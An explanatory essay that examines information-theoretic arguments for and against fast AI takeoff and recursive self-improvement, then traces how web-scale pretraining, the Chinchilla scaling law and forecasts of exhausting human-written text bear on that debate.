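Yudkowsky also described a program of about 400 bits that specifies the laws of a simulated universe. Run on a computer with unlimited memory, it might produce life, then science, then a civilisation spanning galaxies. By the mathematical definition, that whole history contains about 400 bits of information. One human brain contains far more, because picking it out from all possible brains takes a great deal of information. Yet the civilisation would be far better at mathematics than the person. Thomas McCabe had argued on SL4 that June that a billion PCs probably have a complexity within a few orders of magnitude of one PC's, but that this doesn't limit how much thinking they can do.

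These examples refute the claimed proof that self-improvement is impossible, but they don't show that a real AI could do the same, because the simulated universe needs an absurd amount of computing. Yudkowsky argued that looking at the stars won't teach anyone mathematics that a large enough simulation couldn't, but he conceded that it does help in "figuring out where in the universe you are". That concession matters more for the data-bottleneck objection than the examples do, because much of biology is knowledge of this second kind. The laws of physics permit many chemistries of life, and somebody has to look at cells to find out which one evolved on Earth.

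*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves a stronger theorem that the critics could have used. It considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and try to predict the next bit. For any such predictor, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what it predicts. This sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, because generating it takes only the predictor and a little code to flip each prediction. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as simple as itself, so a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least roughly n.

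This result connects a program's complexity to its ability to learn every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences built to defeat it. A closed program cannot escape that limit. But Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, also proved that a very simple predictor can learn some sequences at any level of complexity, such as a long random string that repeats forever. His proof of the limit gives the predictor unlimited data from the sequence, so the predictor doesn't fail for lack of data.

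### A hidden coin and conclusions not yet drawn

The argument came back in 2023, when a Twitter user named Anton defined intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions and reasoned that a better predictor must have higher Kolmogorov complexity. On this view, a program can't improve itself, because it would have to output something more complex than itself, which is impossible. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, denied that better predictors are always more complex. A short program can specify an ideal reasoner, while a flawed reasoner may need a very long program that describes exactly how it goes wrong in each case.

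A commenter under the reply found a version of Anton's argument that works. If a program is already the shortest one that predicts as well as it does, any better predictor must be at least as long, so the program cannot improve itself much. Another commenter answered that the first self-improving AI, written by people, would hardly be the shortest program for its level of skill. How much the theorem limits self-improvement therefore depends on how far the system starts from the best possible design.

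Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with part of Anton's argument. If someone flips a coin and hides the result, he wrote, an AI that doesn't know how it landed can't build a successor that does. But an AI told the axioms of mathematics doesn't instantly know every theorem, so it can improve by proving more of them. An AI can also study data that people have already recorded. Byrnes believed that no AI had yet watched all 100,000 years of video on YouTube.

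Byrnes also pointed out that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, has almost the same source code, and so almost the same complexity, whether it is set to play one game against itself or 10²⁰ games, but it plays well only after the longer run. Mahoney's claim that an agent able to build a better agent would already be as intelligent as the better one has the same flaw, because it counts whatever a system could eventually produce as something it can do now. Yudkowsky mocked this reasoning as the view that Einstein's mother "must have been one heck of a physicist".

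Byrnes also counts going from one AI to a million cooperating copies as self-improvement, but the data-processing inequality still limits what the copies can learn. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) explains that one report may draw out only part of what the evidence contains, so further reports can add something, but all the reports together cannot reveal more about the world than the evidence does. A million detectives might notice a contradiction in a case file that one of them missed, but they could not examine a fingerprint that nobody had collected.

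### Bostrom's equation and Benthall's four factors

None of these arguments gives a speed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom offered a simple equation for one:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). If the system works on improving itself, O grows with I. If O = αI + β and R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

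Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pointed out that recalcitrance (R) may rise as well, because a system makes the easy discoveries first. Suppose intelligence (I) grows at a rate of O/R, where optimization power (O) is I + 1. With R fixed at 1, the growth rate is 11 when I is 10 and 1,001 when I is 1,000. If R is instead 0.1I + 1, the growth rates at the same levels are 5.5 and 9.9, and the rate never passes 10. Growth then becomes linear, and Benthall concluded that there would be no explosion.

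But linear growth isn't always slow. If I = 1 is human level and time is measured in weeks, the second system passes 100 times human level within a few months. As Benthall noted, the equation has no units, so we can't use it to tell whether a takeoff is fast. The linear result also depends on recalcitrance rising in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance rises only with the square root of intelligence, intelligence grows roughly with the square of time.

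To find out how recalcitrance behaves, Benthall looked at prediction, which he considered part of intelligence in any field. Bayes' rule describes an ideal predictor:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

The prior P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before the data D arrive, and P(H|D) is its probability afterwards. Benthall found four ways for a system that updates probabilities this way to predict better.

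| What the system improves | Benthall's limit | His reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the calculation | A perfect Bayesian update | Nothing can be more accurate than exact |
| Speed of the calculation | The hardware | Better algorithms help only until the hardware is fully in use |
| The prior | The true prior, which the system cannot reach by its own efforts | The prior is whatever the system did not learn from data |
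| The data | None | The cost depends on the environment, so recalcitrance is unknown |

Only data has no upper limit, and a system cannot collect data by thinking. Benthall inferred that a self-improving system would mainly need better data and faster hardware, and that regulators should pay more attention to those than to algorithms. He called this "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion.

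The claim about priors is the weakest part of the model. A Bayesian system cannot, by definition, learn its prior from data, but real AI systems have learning methods that act like priors, and researchers change those methods all the time. A system could do the same by trying many learning methods on half of its old data and keeping whichever best predicts the other half. It would then learn more from each later observation without having collected anything new. Yudkowsky's coin that repeats heads, tails, tails is an example, because a learner with a better prior than Laplace's rule could find the pattern in the same flips.

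Benthall's limits on accuracy and speed are sound, but he didn't estimate how far any system is from them. If an AI's software wastes 99.9% of what its hardware could do, it can become a thousand times faster before it reaches the limit. To test accuracy, Zenil and colleagues gave 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, sequences of digits that small programs had generated, and compared their predictions with those of a simple counting rule closely related to Laplace's. A predictor that blends many rules and gives 10% of its weight to the counting rule can never fall more than log₂ 10 bits (3.32 bits) behind it. None of the models stayed within that margin. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind and the median was 36.5 bits behind, which is equivalent to giving the correct sequence roughly 100 billion times less probability than the counting rule did.

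Zenil and colleagues use this result to argue that language models don't carry out ideal induction. The result also suggests that these models, at least, could infer much more from short sequences without seeing more of them. The models were not built for this task, so their gap from ideal induction may be larger or smaller for questions about the world.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, from May 2008, is about how much more a mind could learn from the data it has. In a world where the average IQ is 140 by present standards, stars begin to flicker at a rate of one bit per second. Over about a month and a half, the flickers form a grid of 4,194,304 bits. Scientists study it for ten years before a second grid arrives, and a third follows ten years after that. From small differences between the grids, they work out the physics of another universe,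 where slow and rather stupid beings are running Earth as a simulation. The humans eventually trick these beings into building nanotechnology for them. The plot takes humanity half a billion years, but only three days pass for the beings outside.

Yudkowsky argued that "even Einstein did not come within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. He added that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a serious hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

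He acknowledged limits on what a mind can learn from data. One extra bit, he wrote, cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. So n yes-or-no observations can separate at most 2ⁿ hypotheses. Thirty observations can pick out one hypothesis in a billion, but only if each answer cuts the remaining probability in half. If each removes just a quarter, the search takes about 72 observations.

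By this count a few frames look like plenty. A basic webcam image of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour for each, contains about 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain more than five times as much as the aliens' first grid. But most of those bits describe the apple's skin and the background. What they reveal about its fall comes down to three heights, y₁, y₂ and y₃. If the frames are a time τ apart, the acceleration is

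a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / τ²

If the camera can measure this to one part in a thousand, the frames supply only about ten bits of information about the acceleration, which specify its size but not its cause.

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal listed several theories that fit the same frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or objects might speed up downwards unless something stops them. Each theory predicts the same three heights once its acceleration is set to the measured value, so the frames provide zero bits for choosing between them, and the AI keeps whatever preference it had beforehand. If it favours simple theories, and Newton's theory together with an enormous unseen planet takes 40 more bits to describe than a plain downward force, it will still consider Newton's theory about a trillion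 times less likely.

More frames of the same kind wouldn't help much. Newton's theory predicts that the apple's acceleration changes with height, but by only about three parts in ten million over a metre, several thousand times too little for this camera to detect. It also predicts that two apples in view attract each other. For apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, titotal calculates a force of about two trillionths of a newton, and the force of a gentle breeze is billions of times stronger. In ten seconds, with nothing else acting on them, each apple would move roughly a billionth of a metre. titotal's published distance is ten times smaller because it wasn't divided by the apple's mass, but the conclusion is the same. Henry Cavendish measured this kind of attraction in the 1790s, with a heavy lead ball and a delicate balance shielded from the wind. The evidence that favoured Einstein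 over Newton was just as specialised, including a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

titotal ended with a trick. The pictures of an apple and some grass that accompanied the article were computer graphics, and the software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky and titotal were partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI would have general relativity under consideration. titotal took this to mean that the AI would give it a fairly high probability, but acknowledged that other readings were possible. The weaker claim could well be true, but then the frames contribute little, since a mind that invents geometries for fun could write down Einstein's equations without seeing them. The stronger claim fails because the frames don't contain the evidence to support a fairly high probability. The humans in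 the story also bring their own world's physics and mathematics to the alien grids, an advantage that an AI with only a webcam would lack.

titotal agreed that an AI could work out the laws of physics "way, way faster" than people did from the same experiments. The history of relativity supports this. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that Einstein had too little experimental data to reach general relativity by generalising from observations. He had to leap to a new set of assumptions and then work out their consequences. One of his starting points was that a person in a closed lift cannot tell gravity from acceleration. This is the same ambiguity that titotal found in the apple video, and Einstein turned it into a principle. He also knew the results of two centuries of astronomy, so his example shows how much a mind can do with little new data, not with little data altogether.

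Several groups have tried to repeat such discoveries with AI. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity. According to Zhang, the independent researcher Michael Hla tried something similar with text from before 1900. He described experiments to his model and gave it the thought experiment about the lift. One of its answers about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. Most of its answers only sounded like physics. Another team used a 1930 cutoff, but its model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, so later text had probably slipped into the training data.

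Sendhil Mullainathan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. A better learner could have found the single law that the simulated orbits followed, and physicists did develop quantum theory and relativity within a few decades of 1900. These failures are therefore mainly evidence about present learning methods, and they don't support the claim that the old data contained too little information.

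### Information for learners with limited computing power

The classical theorems assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define information for an observer who has to finish within a time limit T. Among all programs P that run within the limit, choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives to the data X, and E is the average over the data the source might produce. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure this observer can find in the data. The other term, evaluated for the same program, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer.

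Coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, and a repeating pattern has little of either. A pseudorandom generator, which turns a short secret key into a long string of random-looking bits, shows why the time limit matters. To an observer with unlimited time, the string contains no more information than the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator's output looks almost entirely random to any observer with a realistic time limit. Computation alone can therefore increase the information in data as measured for a time-limited observer, although in this case the observer gets nothing useful from it.

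To see when computation creates something worth learning, researchers trained language models on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either on or off. At each step, a rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The models saw a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Under rule 15, they soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. All three rules are equally short, and the training data took the same amount of computing to produce.

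A limited learner can even need more knowledge than the process that made its data. Finzi and colleagues quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. A model that predicts the murderer's name just before the detective reveals it must have worked out the crime from the clues, but the novelist may have picked a culprit first and then written clues to match. Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with rule 30 by hiding part of the starting row from the models. The models learned to infer the missing part, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits.

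The order of the data also affected how much the models learned. Records of chess games usually list the moves and then the final position. When the researchers put the final position first in the same games, the games were harder for the models to predict, but the models learned more structure from them. Training on the reordered games also made the models better at judging who was ahead in a position, though no better at chess puzzles.

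Epiplexity explains how AlphaZero can fill megabytes with chess knowledge when the rules of chess fit on a page, which Mahoney's argument left puzzling. Computation can increase the information that a limited learner is able to use, but it can't reveal hidden coins. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes a related measure as letting computation create information "in violation of the classical data processing inequality", but that inequality is about Shannon's mutual information, for which it still holds.

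The theory also includes a limit that favours the critics. For data that follow the usual kind of scaling law, Finzi and colleagues calculate how much structure a model could extract from a fixed dataset of D tokens as computing power grows without end:

S∞ = β/(1 − β) · D₀^β · D^(1−β)

D₀ and β are constants fitted to the data. If β were 0.3, ten times as much data would raise this ceiling about fivefold, while extra computing would not raise it. But the constants come from present training methods, and a better method might have different ones. Epiplexity measures how much a model learns, but not whether any of it will be useful for a particular task.

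### Which claims have proofs?

The proofs apply to closed systems. One theorem shows that a closed program's complexity can grow only logarithmically, and another that no amount of processing can increase the information that evidence contains about an outside fact. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* stresses that the second result no longer limits a system to its original data once the system has another source correlated with what it is trying to learn, such as an environment or an independent checker. Most AI development is open in this way. Chen and colleagues, whose survey takes the sceptical findings seriously, note that none of these results limits what AI can achieve through partial self-improvement under human direction.

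The counterexamples to Mahoney and Anton show that intelligence doesn't, in general, require rising complexity. Benthall's conclusion that an intelligence explosion is unlikely depends on how quickly recalcitrance rises, which he didn't measure. Yudkowsky's belief that minds could do vastly more with the data they have is plausible for mathematics and for large bodies of scientific results, but his evidence was a story. Finzi and colleagues prove that some data contain structure that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which they call "very modest". They think it likely that a short program can generate data with far more structure than its own length, but they haven't proved it. The theorems don't establish how much present AI systems could still learn from the data they already have.

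## What did training on web text change?

Early critics of fast takeoff usually imagined an AI that starts out knowing little and has to learn the rest through its own senses and experiments. By the late 2000s, though, people had put much of what they knew on the web, where a computer could copy it. A machine that learns from a medical article gets the results of a finished clinical trial without having to wait for patients to recover.

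### A trillion words and no way to learn from them

In March 2009 three researchers at Google, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira, argued that this record was worth more than clever theories of language. Pereira (2009) announced their article in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, which urged researchers to "stop acting as if our goal is to author extremely elegant theories". Their main example was a collection of word counts that Google made in 2006 from a trillion words of web pages. The older Brown Corpus had only a million words, but linguists had labelled the grammar of each one and corrected the labels by hand. Google's collection had no labels and contained many spelling mistakes and broken sentences. They thought its size more than made up for these flaws because it captured even rare habits of speech.

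"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" also offered an explanation for why machines were better at translation and speech recognition than at other language tasks. People translate documents and write captions every day for their own purposes, so many finished examples already exist. Hardly anyone marks up the grammar of sentences unless a researcher pays for it. The same explanation implies a gap in what the web can teach, because the web contains very little of what people do without writing it down.

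In 2009 nobody knew how to extract most of this knowledge. Google's counts covered sequences of up to five words, so a program could use at most four words to predict the next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that longer sequences capture more grammar and meaning, but most of them occur rarely or never, so the program has little or nothing to count. The three researchers thought their corpus could support a complete model of certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the model from the data".

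Neural networks made this possible because they represent words as points in a space where words with similar uses lie close together, so what a network learns about coffee partly carries over to tea. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition had depended on ImageNet, a set of millions of pictures that people had labelled by hand. Predicting the next token needs no such labels, because the text itself contains the right answer, so language models could be trained on ordinary web pages.

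### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it learns. It was trained on about 40 gigabytes of text, roughly 10 billion tokens, from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. GPT-2 could summarise and translate a little, though poorly, without being trained specifically for either task. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, mostly from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. It could often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request.

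GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a third of the number of words Google had counted in 2006, so a shortage of text cannot explain why nobody had built such a model in the meantime. Researchers lacked a design that could learn from long passages and the computing power to train it. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), training took about 4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, increasing about 70 times at each step.

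### The Chinchilla scaling law

For two years after GPT-3, developers built larger models but still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. They were following a 2020 analysis, which recommended that a developer with ten times the computing power make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) tested this advice at DeepMind by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, they concluded that the advice was wrong and that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 3.2 times larger and use 3.2 times as much data.

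The 2020 study went wrong partly because of how it set the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers lower this rate during training, but the study used the same schedule for every run and measured results partway through, before the rate had come down. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, which made small amounts of data look less useful than they were.

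Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the model's average error per token on new text. The unit is the nat, which equals 1.44 bits.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, since nobody can fully predict what people will write.
- A/N^a is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
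- B/D^b is the extra error that comes from limited training data.
- A, B, a and b are constants fitted to the results.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots on a chart in the original paper, and found that these constants fitted them badly. The original team confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding had also made the fit worse. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

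The correction greatly reduces the amount of data developers seem to need. At Chinchilla's computing budget, the original constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, while the corrected ones imply about 20. The lower figure agrees with the two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used and is the source of the usual rule of thumb. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, Hoffmann and colleagues' most direct method called for 216 trillion tokens and the faulty formula for 1,426 trillion. Anyone who used the formula to forecast a data shortage would have overestimated the data needed by a factor of more than six.

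Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion with one full-scale comparison. They trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same computing budget as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best AI to score only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later.

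### Why data becomes the scarcer input

The corrected formula can be applied to GPT-3 with some caution, because its constants come from smaller models and from DeepMind's text rather than OpenAI's. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so increasing the parameters tenfold requires the same compute as increasing the tokens tenfold.

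| Training run | Error from model size | Error from limited data | Total error, including E |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.027 | 0.132 | 1.976 |
| Ten times the tokens | 0.059 | 0.057 | 1.933 |
| Infinitely many parameters, same tokens | 0 | 0.132 | 1.949 |

By this calculation, ten times as much text would have improved GPT-3 more than infinitely many parameters. GPT-3 was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, and when a model is that large relative to its data, adding parameters reduces only the error due to limited model size, which is already small.

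Following the 20-to-1 rule keeps the two errors roughly in balance, but it requires more training text as computing power grows. With D = 20N, training takes 120N² operations, so using four times as much computing power requires twice as many tokens. Forethought cites an estimate that the computing power used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, which would double the demand for text every year. A developer with enough money can buy more chips but can't buy another internet's worth of text. Forecasts of when the text would run out soon followed.

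*The Scaling Paradox* makes the returns to data look even worse. It defines accuracy as one divided by the error and, using the 2020 scaling laws, calculates that the data needed rises with the eleventh power of accuracy, so halving the error would take about 2,000 times as much data. This fairly describes the fitted curves, but the error is a poor guide to what a model can do. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total error was only 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but Chinchilla gave almost a fifth fewer wrong answers on MMLU.

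### How practice has moved since 2022

The 20-to-1 rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A company with millions of users may save money by training a small model on far more text than the rule recommends. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. If the formula still holds this far outside the range of the original experiments, that model should predict text about as well as GPT-3. Training the Llama model took more than twice as much computing as training GPT-3, but it needs less than a twentieth as much to write each word.

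| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3, smallest version | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | About 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Qwen3, 32-billion version | 2025 | 32 billion | 36 trillion | About 1,100 |
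| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1 trillion | About 30 trillion | About 30 |

The figures for the later models come from their developers, Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally do not publish theirs. About half of Kimi K2.5's training tokens come from a second round of pretraining that mixed text with images.

The ratio of tokens to parameters has also become harder to interpret. Kimi K2.5 uses only about 32 billion of its trillion parameters for any one token. If only those are counted, it was trained on more than 900 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues also point to work from 2024 which found that the best ratio is lower when the data is better.

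### Bostrom's fast reader

In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered what would happen if an AI could read what people had already written. He imagined a successor to TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. The successor would read as fast as TextRunner but understand as well as a ten-year-old. It would think faster and remember better than an adult but know much less, so Bostrom supposed that it might be about as capable as a person overall. Within a few weeks it would master everything in the Library of Congress and become at least weakly superintelligent. He called such ready-made material a "content overhang".

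He was right about the speed. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported pretraining its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read that much.

But Bostrom's argument applied only if the AI reached human level without having had access to the material or without having been able to digest it. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an October 2014 session of a LessWrong reading group, doubted that this would happen and asked why such an AI would not already have read most of the internet while it was a stupider system learning to read. Another participant suggested that weaker systems might not be able to read at all, but conceded that this only replaced one unexplained jump with another.

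The participant was right to doubt it. GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of tokens and scored 43.9% on MMLU. Guessing gives 25%, untrained people averaged 34.5%, and human experts score about 90%. Chinchilla was trained on almost five times as much text but scored only 32% on the high-school mathematics questions. These models could recall far more facts than any person but were much worse at reasoning, almost the reverse of Bostrom's clever but ignorant reader.

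A large part of the gain that Bostrom expected during a takeoff therefore came before one, spread over several years and several companies. An AI that reaches human level now has already read the web, so it cannot become superintelligent by reading it for the first time, though it could still get more out of a second reading if it were a better learner. It would also start with an advantage over people, because a trained model can be copied in minutes, along with everything it has learned. One commenter in the reading group overlooked this when arguing that a new AI would not be fully capable at once, since people take 16 years to grow up and another 20 to become leading hardware designers.

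### Was data the limit all along?

Critics of fast takeoff can fairly point out that language models became useful only after developers trained them on an enormous amount of human knowledge. This fits Hanson's view that content matters more than architecture. The experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues provide half of the test that Hanson and Yudkowsky lacked, since they trained similar designs on different amounts of text, and more text reliably produced a better model. On this reading, the models' intelligence comes from knowledge that people spent centuries acquiring, and progress should slow down once developers have used all of it.

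The other half of the test would be to train different designs on the same text, and here the history favours the defenders. Google had a trillion words by 2006, but programs that counted words learned little from them, while GPT-3 later learned a great deal from fewer. That would be hard to explain if data had been the limit all along. Developers had also not been making the best use of what they had. The LessWrong contributor rwallace assumed in 2010 that they were, but Gopher shows that a leading laboratory could badly misjudge the balance between data and computing.

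Defenders can also say that critics mistook the time people need to gather knowledge for the time a machine needs to acquire it. This is true of anything already written down, which is a large concession because it includes most of what students learn from books. It isn't true of facts that nobody has recorded, so the success of pretraining doesn't affect the experiment version of the objection. That success supports the training-data version's claim that present systems need huge numbers of examples, but refutes the assumption that collecting them must be slow, at least while the supply lasts.

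The critics' worst mistakes were about whether machines could learn from ordinary text. Szabo thought that such text was almost meaningless to computers. Hanson predicted that AIs able to use Cyc, the hand-built store of common knowledge, would be feasible well before AIs able to use random human writings, but the opposite happened. Hanson also dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Developers have since added other kinds of training, but raw text and a general-purpose network took them much further than he expected.

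Many defenders of fast takeoff expected a small program so well designed that it would need little data. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's forecast of a "fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The programs were fairly small, but they needed most of the public web and some of the largest computers in the world. Several companies improved them in parallel over years. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's forecast, because he didn't specify when in AI's development the increase would happen, but it does show that AI could become widely useful by a route he had not emphasised.

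Steven Byrnes still defends the older picture in *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement*. He doesn't expect language models to reach superintelligence. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that the human brain uses and language models lack. Once a system built on that core does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of further research. Researchers who got stuck could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works, a content overhang that would help them rather than the machine.

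One critic replied that language models also have a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide, and that it took many years of research to get from there to present systems. The critic also expected developers to combine any new design with human text, because that would give them a useful product sooner, and so to pass through the range of human ability more gradually. Byrnes doubted that imitation would help such a system and thought it might even get in the way of understanding. Nobody has built such a design, so evidence from pretraining cannot settle the disagreement.

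## Did human-written text run out, and how far can a fixed stock be stretched?

Developers' demand for text was growing much faster than the web, and in 2022 researchers began to estimate when demand would catch up with supply.

### Forecasts of exhaustion

The best-known forecasts come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of public text written by people. Accounts differ on when their first version forecast that high-quality text would run out. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data* reports that the forecast was by 2026. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, give 2024 for high-quality English text, if developers kept building larger models and followed the Chinchilla scaling law.

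Even people at Epoch did not assume that running out of text would stop AI progress. According to a comment under *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures*, the group had a "soft consensus" that data would probably be a smaller obstacle than computing power, though this was based more on intuition than on rigorous research. In 2023 Amodei estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall the scaling of AI.

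In their 2024 revision of the forecast, Villalobos and colleagues started from Google's index, which covers roughly the part of the web that search engines can reach. The index held about 250 billion pages, with an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page. At about four bytes per token, that gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they arrived at a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

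Much of that text is of little use for training. From filtering experiments, they judged that developers could use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. They then multiplied the stock by three to five, because a model can learn from good text more than once. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition multiplies it by four, 510 trillion tokens become about 400 trillion, close to the figure in their projection. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, gives about 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

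The largest datasets known at the time of the revision had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion in a little over four years. The revision's median estimate for when a dataset would use the whole stock was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. A training run on the whole stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations, some 2,500 times as many as GPT-4's. If developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to use, they would reach the limit about a year sooner.

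Other sources of human text would not much delay the date when text runs out. Private messages and closed social networks might bring the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but that would delay it by only about a year and a half, and training on them would badly violate people's privacy. Ten million people paid to type for eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

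Villalobos and colleagues still thought developers would probably get past the shortage by using data more efficiently, training models on other kinds of data, and generating data with models. They expected these methods to replace adding more human-written text as a way of improving AI.

### Sutskever and "peak data"

Talk of a "data wall" spread in 2024. That November Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another AI company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A month later, at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", according to the transcript in *Pre-training Is Dead*. He argued that computing power keeps growing but "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that the field had reached "peak data".

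Other accounts of the talk make it sound less final. Low (2024) reproduces a press report in which Sutskever also says that existing data can take AI further. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* reports that he expected agents and synthetic data to come next. Sutskever gave no date for the end of pretraining, so the forecast can't be judged right or wrong.

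He was right that the supply barely grows. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of web text at 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. People also write a shrinking share of the new text. A 2026 study based on the Internet Archive, cited by Pew Research Center, found signs of AI authorship in 35% of new material.

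But developers had not used up the web. If 10% to 40% of Epoch's 510 trillion tokens were good enough to train on, the usable stock was between 51 and 204 trillion. That September, Alibaba had announced that it trained its Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, equal to 9% to 35% of that stock.

### Did progress slow down?

Datasets kept growing for at least a few months after the talk. Alibaba trained Qwen3 in 2025 on 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier, so the trend had held. At that rate, a 2026 model would have used 86 trillion tokens, but Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 that year on only about 30 trillion. That could be an early sign of scarcity, or Moonshot may have preferred a smaller and cleaner dataset. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the stock OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have used.

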